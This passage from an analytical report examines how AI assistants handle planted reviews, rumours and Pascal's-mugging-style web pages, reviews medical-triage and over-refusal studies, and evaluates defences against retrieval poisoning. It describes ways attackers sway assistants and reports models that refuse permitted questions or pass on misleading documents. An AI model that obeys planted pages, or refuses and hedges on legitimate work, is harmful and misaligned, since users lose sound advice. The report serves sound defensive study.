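The maxmin assistant switches from recommending the supplement to advising against it, while the expected-utility assistant's assessment barely changes. A competitor could cause this switch by posting an anonymous comment saying that about a third of the site's reviews are paid for. The comment needs no proof; it works if the assistant can't rule the claim out and therefore extends its range to include it.

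An expected-utility assistant weighs the rumour by its probability of being true. Suppose it would otherwise put *h* at 0.95, and the rumour implies that *h* is 0.5. It would advise against the supplement only if it gave the rumour at least a 56% chance of being true. A maxmin assistant would advise against it as long as the rumour was plausible enough to enter the set. Minimax regret is between the two, because its advice changes only when the lowest *h* falls to 0.32.

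The option of referring the user to a pharmacist makes the assistant's advice easier to change, but the change does less harm. A value of 0.95 is barely high enough for a recommendation when referral is available, so even an expected-utility assistant would refer the user if it gave the rumour a 1.5% chance of being true. If the review was honest, referral is 0.13 worse for the user than a recommendation, whereas advising against the supplement is 0.70 worse. The pharmacist may also know that the rumour is baseless.

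Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices out of habit. In real life an opponent can often change the odds, so people learn to avoid unclear odds, and they carry this habit over to a laboratory urn where nobody can change them. Siniscalchi doubts that so many participants in so many countries are making this mistake, and cites an experiment designed to control for it. With planted evidence, however, there is a real opponent, so the habit of caution is not misplaced when applied to *h*.

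Treating the problem as a game means asking how other players will respond to the caution. If competitors know that an unsupported doubt is enough to block a recommendation, they will spread such doubts. An assistant should treat a rumour as another report from a source with its own motives and probability of honesty. It should lower the bottom of its range only for evidence that survives this scrutiny, such as payment records or a pattern of identical reviews.

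### An adversary who knows the numbers

A rumour is less likely to stop an expected-utility assistant from recommending a product, but the assistant depends on its estimate of *h* staying accurate. Suppose it uses 0.95 for one review site and 0.9 for another. A seller can ask about a few products and discover that a "safe" review leads to a recommendation if it is on the first site, but to a referral if it is on the second. Sellers then concentrate on the first site.

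If their reviews reduce the true *h* there to 0.5, recommending has an expected loss of 1.26, more than three times the loss from referral. The assistant still calculates a loss of 0.39, so it keeps recommending. Each user is harmed in a single conversation, and the seller never has to trade with the assistant. A maxmin assistant that allowed for values as low as 0.9 on both sites would have referred users all along.

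An assistant could detect a drop in *h* by tracking the share of reviews that say "safe". In this model, that share rises from 75% when *h* is 0.95 to 87% when *h* is 0.5, so an assistant that saw the rise could lower its estimate of *h*. Sellers could hide the drop by also posting complaints about competitors' products, which would bring the share back down and hurt those competitors.

### Stakes that outgrow their probability

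Someone can also try to control the answer of an assistant that maximizes expected utility by claiming an enormous loss. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes the best-known version, *Pascal's mugging*, which it credits to Yudkowsky (2007) and Bostrom (2009). A stranger threatens an astronomical punishment unless the victim hands over something small. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the punishment is so large that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it makes complying look worthwhile.

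A web page can do the same. Suppose the assistant has taken the "safe" review at face value, so recommending beats referral by 0.13. It then reads a page claiming that the supplement carries a new infection that will kill a million people if anyone takes it. If each death counts as a loss of 10, the assistant should abandon its recommendation unless the probability that the page is right is below about one in 77 million. Few reasoners could defend a probability that small. If the assistant does, whoever wrote the page can change "a million" to "a billion", which makes the threshold a thousand times smaller.

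Treating larger claims as less likely to be true helps only if their probability falls at least as fast as the claimed stakes rise. Some idealised models of reasoning fail this condition because they give higher probabilities to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe. A few extra symbols can turn a thousand into a number with a thousand digits, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probabilities shrink.

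*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, in such a model, an agent with a computable measure of value has finite, well-defined expected utilities only if that measure has an upper and a lower limit. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the problem to an agent that chooses a whole policy. If outcomes can be both good and bad without limit, the agent's expected utility is undefined, so it can't rank its options.

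Maxmin gives no protection. It uses the highest plausible probability of the disaster, so uncertainty about that probability makes the mugging easier.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) reports that many decision theorists respond by requiring a limit on utilities. With losses limited to 1,000 in the supplement case, a claim could overturn the recommendation only if its probability was above about one in 7,700. The author of the page would gain nothing by adding more victims. But the assistant would also treat a real danger to a thousand people as no worse than a danger to a hundred, and it would still have to judge whether an anonymous claim's probability was above one in 7,700. *Evaluating the Infinite* keeps unlimited utilities and gives infinite prospects definite sizes so that they can be compared, but any ordinary probability of an infinite reward still outweighs every finite reward.

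*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) replaces expected utility with *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching some. Tarsney shows that when people are already very uncertain how well things will turn out, this rule requires many of the same choices as expected utility, but it doesn't require them to accept options whose advantage depends on a sufficiently small probability of an extreme outcome. An assistant could therefore follow this rule and ignore the page about the infection.

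Another reply is to build the penalty into the prior. Suppose the assistant gives a claim of *N* deaths a probability of *c*/*N*, where *c* is a constant. The expected loss is then 10*c* no matter how many deaths the author invents, and the recommendation doesn't change if *c* is below 0.013. A larger *c* would let even a claim of one death change the advice, which may be right for an ordinary side effect. But true reports of large disasters also start with very low probabilities, so the assistant needs correspondingly strong evidence to believe them.

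Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends a simpler policy in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He read an unorthodox account of ancient history and found it convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he didn't know, feeling convinced was weak evidence of who was right, so he stopped acting on such arguments even when he couldn't refute them.

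An assistant could follow a similar policy. When it can't check a claim, it could search or make a referral, but never recommend or warn on its own authority. It would look for any sign of the outbreak from a health authority and find none, without having to decide whether the chance of infection is one in a million or one in a trillion. The same policy would stop a rumour about paid reviews from making the assistant switch from recommending the supplement to advising against it, though competitors could still use rumours to cause unnecessary referrals.

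The policy can be exploited too, because it favours whoever controls the means of checking. A manufacturer that keeps its test results secret can make every early complaint about a harmful product impossible to confirm. If the assistant knows the manufacturer has withheld the results, it should count this against the product, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would.

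## What does overcaution cost?

Referring the user to a pharmacist whenever a claim is hard to check limits the damage a dishonest page can do, but it also takes up every user's time and doesn't help people who have no pharmacist to ask. Researchers have measured this trade-off most closely in medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Their results suggest that assistants differ more in how readily they act on danger than in how well they recognise it.

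### Cautious about what?

Sending someone with chest pain to hospital guards against a missed heart attack, but if the cause is a pulled muscle, the patient loses a night and other patients wait longer. Similarly, advising against a supplement protects the user from side effects but may leave a real deficiency untreated. An instruction to "be cautious" therefore doesn't determine what an assistant should do until someone decides how bad each error is.

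Suppose a false alarm, sending a patient who doesn't need emergency care, has a loss of *F*, and a miss, keeping home a patient who does, has a loss of *M*. If *p* is the probability that the patient needs emergency care, sending them has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and keeping them home has one of *p* × *M*. The two are equal when

*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Above this threshold, the assistant should send the patient. Only the ratio of the losses matters.

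| A miss is how many times as bad as a false alarm? | Send the patient if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 91% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

An assistant is overcautious when it sends patients to emergency care whose probability of needing it is below the threshold. Many false alarms don't prove overcaution. With a ratio of 10, about ten out of eleven patients at the threshold won't need emergency care, and sending anyone above it is still right.

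### How many emergencies did ChatGPT Health miss?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its assistant for consumer health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 case descriptions written by doctors (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The researchers made 16 versions of each by varying the patient's race and sex, a friend's opinion and obstacles to getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. The table covers the half of the cases for which the doctors considered only one level correct.

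| Correct advice | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health was overcautious about mild cases and not cautious enough about the most serious ones. It told 83 of the 128 patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. It also told 33 of the 64 emergency patients to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. Making it more cautious across the board would have reduced its errors on emergencies but increased the number of patients told to seek care they didn't need.

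More information helped with the mild cases. When the description included findings such as a negative throat swab, the share of home-care patients whom ChatGPT Health sent to a doctor fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. The findings didn't help it recognise emergencies.

The 52% miss rate comes from a narrow set of cases. All 64 emergency answers were about either an asthma attack or ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test of textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 answers.

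The format of the test also affects the results. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six other models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models missed the emergency 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% when answering a patient-style message in their own words, and 21% when answering that message with a single letter.

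Every miss in the free-text answers was advice to get care the same day, which counted as the 24–48 hour level. 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient should check or report. Such conditional advice can be safe while requiring only patients whose check turns out badly to travel, but it can't get credit in a test with one message and one answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results cast doubt on the exact miss rate but don't show that its advice was safe.

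Newer general-purpose assistants have done better on a different set of cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of answers and too much in 5.3%, compared with 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5 made fewer errors in both directions, which a change of threshold alone can't achieve.

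### Inferring the cost ratio from a model's choices

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalysed the ChatGPT Health cases to separate the probability a model gives for an emergency from how it weighs a missed emergency against a false alarm. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should seek it. If a model usually recommends emergency care when it gives a probability above 10% and staying home otherwise, it is acting as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the answers to find the ratio that best explained each model's choices.

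On the main set of 576 cases, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. The other models that Yamin and colleagues highlight, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, caught 94–100%, with false alarms in 12–28%. Yet all the models ranked the cases well, including GPT-5-mini, the small model that ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, each would give the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that much of the gap reflected different priorities rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

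Which result is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and on how many patients have emergencies. With the least favourable figures for the other models, 94% of emergencies caught and false alarms in 28% of non-emergencies, the 576 cases would produce about 4 misses and 143 false alarms, compared with 33 misses and 51 false alarms for ChatGPT Health. The more cautious model is better if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold applies when one case in nine is an emergency, as in this sample. If one in a hundred were an emergency and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be more than about 39 times as bad.

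Yamin and colleagues then told the models in plain language how much worse one error was than the other. Telling GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely when they could reason before answering. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme ratios, and the smallest models hardly adjusted without reasoning.

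When the researchers stated no ratio, the models' implied ratios varied widely, and changing only how long a model reasoned shifted its ratio. A clinic that installs such a model without stating a ratio accepts a value judgement that nobody there made or can easily see.

The researchers note that, even allowing for its low false alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have made possible, so it may not have been applying any single ratio consistently. They also couldn't reproduce the product, because OpenAI had not disclosed its instructions and safeguards, and the version originally tested was no longer available.

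The inferred ratio can also be wrong because it depends on the probability the model gives. Suppose a model gives 5% when asked only for a probability, but its estimate rises to 15% when it has to decide. If it weights a miss six times as heavily as a false alarm, its threshold is 14%, so it sends the patient to emergency care. An analyst who saw only the 5% would infer a ratio of at least 19. Most of the models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning their percentages did not match how often patients needed emergency care. A hospital could work around this by choosing the threshold that gives the best results on cases its own doctors have reviewed.

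### When nobody states the losses

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, mentioning the costs of a decision shifted six small models' probabilities by 10–27 percentage points beyond random variation, depending on the model and the prompt. When the models answered without showing their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same answer. The researchers then trained the models to keep their original probability and choose the action that followed from it. For models trained to give short answers, the shift fell from 16–24 points to 2–12.

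Another test checked whether models notice when they lack a cost they need to make a decision. One case described a student who might drop out and asked whether to offer extra support. The full version gave the cost of unnecessary support as 100 and the cost of a missed dropout as 1,000. Another version replaced the cost of unnecessary support with the time the support takes, about 45 minutes. Given that second version, a coherent model should estimate the probability that the student will drop out, name the missing cost and make no decision.

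When asked for a short answer, untrained models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11–43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for one model and at least 93% for the other five, but the trained models still chose the wrong action in 12–27% of the cases that had all the costs. A system in which one model checked for missing costs and a second made the decision worked better, handling 88–99% of cases correctly for five of the six models.

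Copying this behaviour into an assistant would make it overcautious, because people who ask about a supplement almost never say how bad each outcome would be, and often they don't need to. If the probability of harm is 2.7% and the only alternative is to advise against the supplement, recommending it is best unless harm is more than 36 times as bad as going without it. An assistant needs to ask only when reasonable people could disagree about whether harm is that much worse.

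### How often do assistants refuse, refer or hedge?

Outright refusals of medical questions are usually rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models in nine languages and found refusal rates between zero and 0.44%. GPT-4o had the highest rate, mainly because it refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6% of 610 mental-health conversations, Claude Fable 5 refused 0.5%, and the other models refused none.

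Safeguards against misuse can produce much higher refusal rates. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions on a standard medical exam and 99.4% of those on a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of these questions. Of the 258 exam questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models. When Fable 5 did answer, it was at least as accurate as they were.

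According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. An August update reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. In Anthropic's products, a less capable model answers blocked questions, so the user usually gets a worse answer rather than none. Okonkwo and colleagues used the model through Anthropic's programming interface before the update and saw no sign of this replacement in any of their 1,945 refused questions.

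A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily make a model safer. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design requests, ranging from harmless to potentially dangerous. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones, though six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at telling the two apart, and no better at catching dangerous requests.

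Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones. It reports that Claude Opus 5, however, still responded safely to harmful requests while its refusals of harmless ones were among the lowest of any recent model.

These safeguards respond to dangerous requests, and there is little sign that dangerous evidence also triggers refusals. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models on medical questions with altered evidence and found no refusals in a random sample of 1,600 answers. The altered evidence often misled the models. An assistant can therefore refuse too many legitimate questions and still rely on a planted page.

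AI models refer people to professionals much more often than they refuse to answer. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental-health treatment. When the question came from a patient or caregiver, 95% of the answers advised consulting a professional, compared with 66% when a clinician described the same case. Much of this advice may have been appropriate, but *Curbside Chatbots* doesn't report how many patients needed a professional.

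When an assistant refers almost everyone, the user can't tell which referrals are urgent. Suppose 10% of cases are urgent, and the assistant refers all of those and 94% of the rest. A referred case then has a 10.6% chance of being urgent, compared with 10% for all cases.

Assistants can refer users often while expressing little doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research that found models use few hedging words because their answers favour a helpful, decisive tone. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave 95.6% of their answers a high confidence rating, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency. An assistant that referred users only when its stated confidence was low would have missed all 23 emergencies.

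Needless warnings can also harm the people who receive them. *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overcautious health answers worsen health anxiety, and cites earlier estimates that 30–50% of people who look up health questions online have it. The paper answers the objection that too little caution does more damage by arguing that assistants can reassure anxious people without endangering anyone else. That is true if the assistant gets better at telling mild cases from serious ones, but if it only raises its threshold for warning, it will also reassure some people who are ill.

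### Users and tests that reward guessing

Users often prefer a wrong answer to none. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of correct and false answers and, for most participants, two or four refusals. Participants rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones but were still more satisfied with the false answers than with refusals.

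Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. When the assistant refused two of 18 questions, giving a reason such as conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was small enough to be due to chance. Participants also rated the assistant's other answers as no more accurate than those of an assistant that never refused.

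The refusals in this experiment offered no other source of help, and a wrong answer had no consequences for the participants. People might react better to a referral when they are asking about their own medicines. Still, developers who train assistants on user ratings like these will push the assistants towards answering when they should refer the user elsewhere.

Tests can create the same pressure. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that common benchmarks teach models to guess, an idea that Nahar and colleagues also draw on. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model gets the highest average score by never abstaining. If each wrong answer lost *k* points, answering would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above *k*/(*k*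 + 1). This is the same formula as the triage threshold, and a penalty of nine points would set it at 90%.

A score that penalizes only errors can favor a model that refuses too often. Nahar and colleagues describe a test in which a large Llama 3.1 model made the fewest errors on the questions it attempted, but refused 56.77% of the questions that had an answer. A useful score has to count both errors and refusals of answerable questions, and weight each by how much it harms users.

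### When there is no pharmacist

So far, referral in the supplement case has had a loss of 0.4 for the user's time and trouble. The loss is higher for someone who lives hours from a pharmacy or can't take time off work. Suppose again that the assistant has one "safe" review and knows only that *h* is between 0.5 and 1. The table shows when each rule stops referring the user.

| Rule | Refers until the loss from referral exceeds | Then |
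|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 0.77 | Recommends |
| Expected utility, uniform belief | 0.81 | Recommends |
| Maxmin | 0.97 | Advises against |

A user who goes without a safe supplement suffers a loss of 1. When a referral has a loss of 0.9, under the maxmin rule the user bears almost as great a loss just to find out whether they can take the supplement.

Some users can't follow the referral. If they then go without the supplement, their expected loss is 0.92, the same as if the assistant had advised against it. If they take it anyway, their expected loss is 0.81, the same as if the assistant had recommended it. Under expected utility, referral is no better than a recommendation for these users, and worse if they waste time looking for help. The choice of rule made almost no difference for users with easy access to a pharmacist, but for those without it, expected utility favors recommending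 the supplement and the maxmin rule favors advising against it.

An assistant that doesn't know which users have access to a pharmacist must choose one policy for everyone. If users without access go without the supplement, referring everyone has the higher expected utility until about 78% of users lack access. This policy is right on average, but it consistently leaves users without access worse off. If the assistant asked about access first, it could recommend the supplement to users who can't follow a referral, which would reduce their expected loss by 0.11. If one user in five lacks access, the average gain is about 0.02 per user, so the question has to be quick.

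These users may be a large part of an assistant's audience. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports on a medical journal commentary that attributes patients' growing reliance on chatbots partly to poor access to health care. Advice to see a doctor is little help to someone who turned to an assistant because they couldn't see one.

Assistants may not consider how hard it is for a user to get care. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that mentioning problems with insurance, transport or work had no statistically significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. They included these statements to check for unfair treatment, and in an emergency the advice should stay the same. But a long journey to the doctor is a good reason to suggest that someone with a mild sore throat wait a few days first.

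### Who should set the ratio?

The people harmed by each error often don't choose the ratio. In the supplement case, either error harms mostly the user. Unnecessary hospital visits also burden other patients and whoever pays for care. An honest seller loses business when an assistant is too suspicious, including when a competitor has planted the doubt. Excluding whole types of source also has a drawback, though blocking user-generated pages only slightly lowered the measured quality of research reports.

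A harmful recommendation leaves a record that a journalist or a court can examine, but hardly anyone will trace a missed benefit back to a needless warning. Fear of blame therefore pushes developers towards too much caution, while user ratings push them towards confident answers. These pressures won't necessarily balance at the level of caution that is best for users.

Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and an anxious parent may reasonably want different trade-offs. They recommend that systems either receive a ratio or ask for one before giving advice, and otherwise use a clearly stated default that puts safety first. Such a default is easy to define in emergency triage, where a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, but harder for a supplement that might treat one illness and cause another.

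When the user bears both losses, the user has the best claim to set the ratio between them. Most people can say whether they would rather risk a side effect or risk going without a product, though few can say whether the side effect is ten or twenty times as bad. The developer still needs a default for users who don't answer. Because a seller's advertising may have persuaded the user that the risk is small, the assistant should ask the user how bad each outcome would be and estimate the probabilities itself.

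In a clinic, doctors are better placed to choose, because they know what happens to patients after a referral and how much capacity is left for other patients. Yamin and colleagues' method would let them choose a ratio and set the model's threshold using a modest number of reviewed cases.

Users shouldn't set the ratio when a mistake could kill strangers. Anthropic set it for biology on its own, although misuse could harm the public and the blocks hindered legitimate users. A regulator would have a stronger claim to speak for both groups, but might not have corrected the excessive blocking as fast as Anthropic did, within two months of launch. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health assistants may need safety tests before release, as medical devices do. If those tests counted only missed emergencies, a developer could pass them by making its assistant tell everyone to go to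 hospital, so a regulator would also have to limit false alarms.

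## Which safeguards put caution into practice, and how well do they work?

Developers can limit how much a few pages influence an answer, give the assistant fact-checks and warnings about sources, have it investigate further before giving risky advice, or calibrate its advice on past cases with known outcomes. Each safeguard resembles one of the decision rules, but researchers have rarely tested how closely. The safeguards generally work well against a few planted pages but badly when one person has written most of the search results.

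### Giving each page one vote

An assistant normally reads all the retrieved pages together, so one false page can discredit the others, as the false article did in Shah and Ozgur's experiment. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a defence called RobustRAG, which keeps the pages apart:

1. The system divides the retrieved pages into small groups, usually of one page each.
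2. The model answers the question from each group separately, or says that the group contains nothing relevant.
3. A fixed procedure combines the answers.

A planted page can then change only its own group's answer. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure is a majority vote. Suppose the search returns ten pages, and nine support one answer while the tenth supports another. If an attacker replaces two of the nine with pages that agree with the tenth, the original answer still wins 7 to 3. If the attacker replaces four, the vote is tied.

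Xiang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee, called a certificate. They count the votes of the pages that the attacker has not replaced. If the leading answer is ahead by more than the number of planted pages, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. With two planted pages, the other eight vote 7 to 1, and the lead of six is large enough for the guarantee. With four, the other six vote 5 to 1, and there is no guarantee because the lead of four only equals the number of planted pages.

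Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest." One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model answer again using only these keywords. Another builds the answer word by word. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities the model gives that word after reading each page. One page can add at most 1 to any word's total. In long answers, if the top two totals are too close, the system uses the word the model would have chosen without any pages.

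The table shows results for the small model Llama 2 7B with ten pages, using voting for multiple choice and keywords for short answers. Certified accuracy is the share of questions the system provably answers correctly, whatever text a single planted page contains.

| Test questions | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
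| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

The first two columns are for clean search results, and they show that the defence reduces accuracy only slightly on these questions. The loss is larger for long answers, with the keyword version lowering the average score for short biographies from 72 to 62 out of 100. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

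The certificate covers only about a third of the short-answer questions, but it accounts for any possible attack. RobustRAG did much better against the attacks the researchers tried, cutting their success rates from often over 80% to 15% or less. An assistant can't compute the certificate for a live question, because doing so requires the correct answer and a clean set of pages.

### Later versions and their assumptions

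*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but replaces the vote with a check for contradictions. A small language model compares every pair of answers, and the system selects the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. The main model then reads those pages in full, so it loses less detail than it would with keywords. With GPT-4o-mini, its biographies scored 80 out of 100, compared with 61 for RobustRAG and 81 with no defence.

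The guarantee holds if at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. Under those conditions, the chance that a planted page gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. If the checker were perfect, the method would work as long as fewer than half the pages were planted.

When two sets of pages are equally large, ReliabilityRAG picks the one with higher-ranked pages, since these are usually harder to plant. In a test that sampled from 50 pages, Mistral-7B answered 72% of RealtimeQA questions correctly both without an attack and with the malicious page ranked last, but only 54% when that page ranked first. This tie-break therefore offers little protection in a data void, where a seller can easily reach the top of the results.

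PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel look for pages whose numerical representations are far from those of most other pages, rather than having the model answer from each page.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible group of, say, three pages and converts each group into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then selects the most central group and gives the model an average of that group's pages. The guarantee holds only if more than half of the groups contain no planted pages, which is much stricter than requiring more than half of the pages to be honest. Ten pages form 120 groups of three. One planted page leaves 84 clean groups, but two leave only 56, which is less than half, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the 7–3 example.

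The guarantee also covers only how far planted pages can shift the numerical representation, measured as an angle, and not whether the answer is correct. In one set of tests with Mistral-7B, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two texts at 90 degrees have no measured similarity, so the guarantee allows a large change in meaning. In practice, the attack in those tests succeeded only 1% of the time.

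In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) run the question through a separate language model with and without each page, and record how the page changes that model's internal state. They subtract the change common to all the pages, discard outliers and keep at most half the pages. Their guarantee assumes that fewer than half the pages are planted, that genuine pages have similar effects and that planted ones have clearly different effects. They acknowledge that some false pages won't meet the last condition.

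The next table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with versions of Mistral-7B. Attacks and settings differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | No attack, undefended | No attack, defended | Attack, undefended | Attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG | 56% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| PRA-RAG | 61% | 60% | 26% | 62% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 69% | 53% | 63% |

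Accuracy can fall much more with other models and questions. PRA-RAG lowered Vicuna-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 67% to 53% when there was no attack. RAGSentinel lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 76% to 61%. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one page, so a defence that discards half the pages may discard a fact needed for the answer.

A defence can also give many wrong answers despite a low attack success rate. In Quan and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 3% of the time against RAGSentinel and 9% against TrustRAG, a rival defence that also uses the model's internal knowledge. But only 68% of answers were correct with RAGSentinel, compared with 80% with TrustRAG. If no answer counts as both correct and a successful attack, RAGSentinel failed in some other way 29% of the time and TrustRAG 11%. RAGSentinel is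 then the better choice only if giving the attacker's answer is more than three times as bad as another failure. TrustRAG's advantage would probably shrink for an obscure supplement that the model's internal knowledge doesn't cover.

### Votes ignore the stakes

The decision rule most similar to these defences is Guo and Kong's trimmed average, which discards the most extreme verdicts to limit the influence of a few hostile experts. The trust region has a similar purpose, but it tones down extreme reports instead of removing them. The tests of all four defences count right and wrong answers without weighting errors by the harm they cause, so the tests don't show how well the defences would approximate either rule in a high-stakes decision.

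The stakes can change the best action even when a clear majority of reviews agree. Suppose seven reviews call the supplement safe and three call it harmful, and the seller planted some of the seven. All the other reviews are honest, independent and right 90% of the time. The table shows the best action when a harmful recommendation has the usual loss of 10 and when it has a loss of 100.

| Planted "safe" reviews | Honest verdicts, safe to harmful | Probability of harm | Best action, loss of 10 | Best action, loss of 100 |
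|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 3 | 0.004% | Recommend | Recommend |
| 2 | 5 to 3 | 0.3% | Recommend | Recommend |
| 3 | 4 to 3 | 2.7% | Recommend | Refer |
| 4 | 3 to 3 | 20% | Refer | Refer |

The majority vote is "safe" in every row. To use it in a decision, the assistant would need to keep the vote count, estimate how many reviews could be planted, and apply the losses. If it keeps only the winning answer, it loses the information it needs to decide when to refer the user.

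### When most pages have one author

All four defences rely on genuine pages outnumbering planted ones. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG's certified accuracy fell to zero when five of ten pages were corrupt. RAGSentinel did well with two planted pages in ten, but with four or more, the attack succeeded more often than the model answered correctly.

Xiang and colleagues consider it realistic to assume only a few planted pages, because search engines make it hard to take over most of the top results. That assumption is reasonable for a common medicine but not for a product like Ulvexa, where every page may come from the fraudster. If the system took a separate answer from each of ten such pages, the answers would all agree, and it would report the fraudster's claim as unanimous.

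These defences can even remove the best evidence. Suppose nine planted reviews call the supplement safe and one honest review calls it harmful. A vote would reject the honest review, and a filter would probably discard it as an outlier. If the assistant knew that a seller had written the other nine, it would ignore them, and the honest review alone would put the probability of harm at 69%. It should then advise against the supplement.

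The underlying problem with these defences is that they count pages, even though pages by the same author are not independent evidence. RobustRAG groups pages that are next to each other in the search results. Developers could instead group pages by suspected author, so that nine reviews from one seller would get one vote. This would work only as well as the system could detect shared authorship, which is difficult when a language model has reworded the copies.

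### Fact-checks and source warnings

Assistants can also look for evidence outside the page. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull proposes that they choose which claims are worth checking, search for evidence, investigate the source, decide what to believe and explain the decision to the user. They could also consult databases of earlier fact-checks, which would help with the many false claims that reappear but not with new ones, such as claims about a supplement someone recently invented.

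Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 fictional scenarios, ten each about charity, finance, health care, law, politics and useless products. In each one, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The documents could get into the summary without hidden instructions. Every model also repeated the task with a sentence refuting the document, with a critical description of its source, and with both.

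| What the model received | Lowest and highest share passed on | Average of the 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| The document alone | 61.7%–98.3% | 88% |
| With a fact-check | 3.3%–76.7% | 39% |
| With a source warning | 0%–50.0% | 15% |
| With both | 0%–31.7% | 5% |

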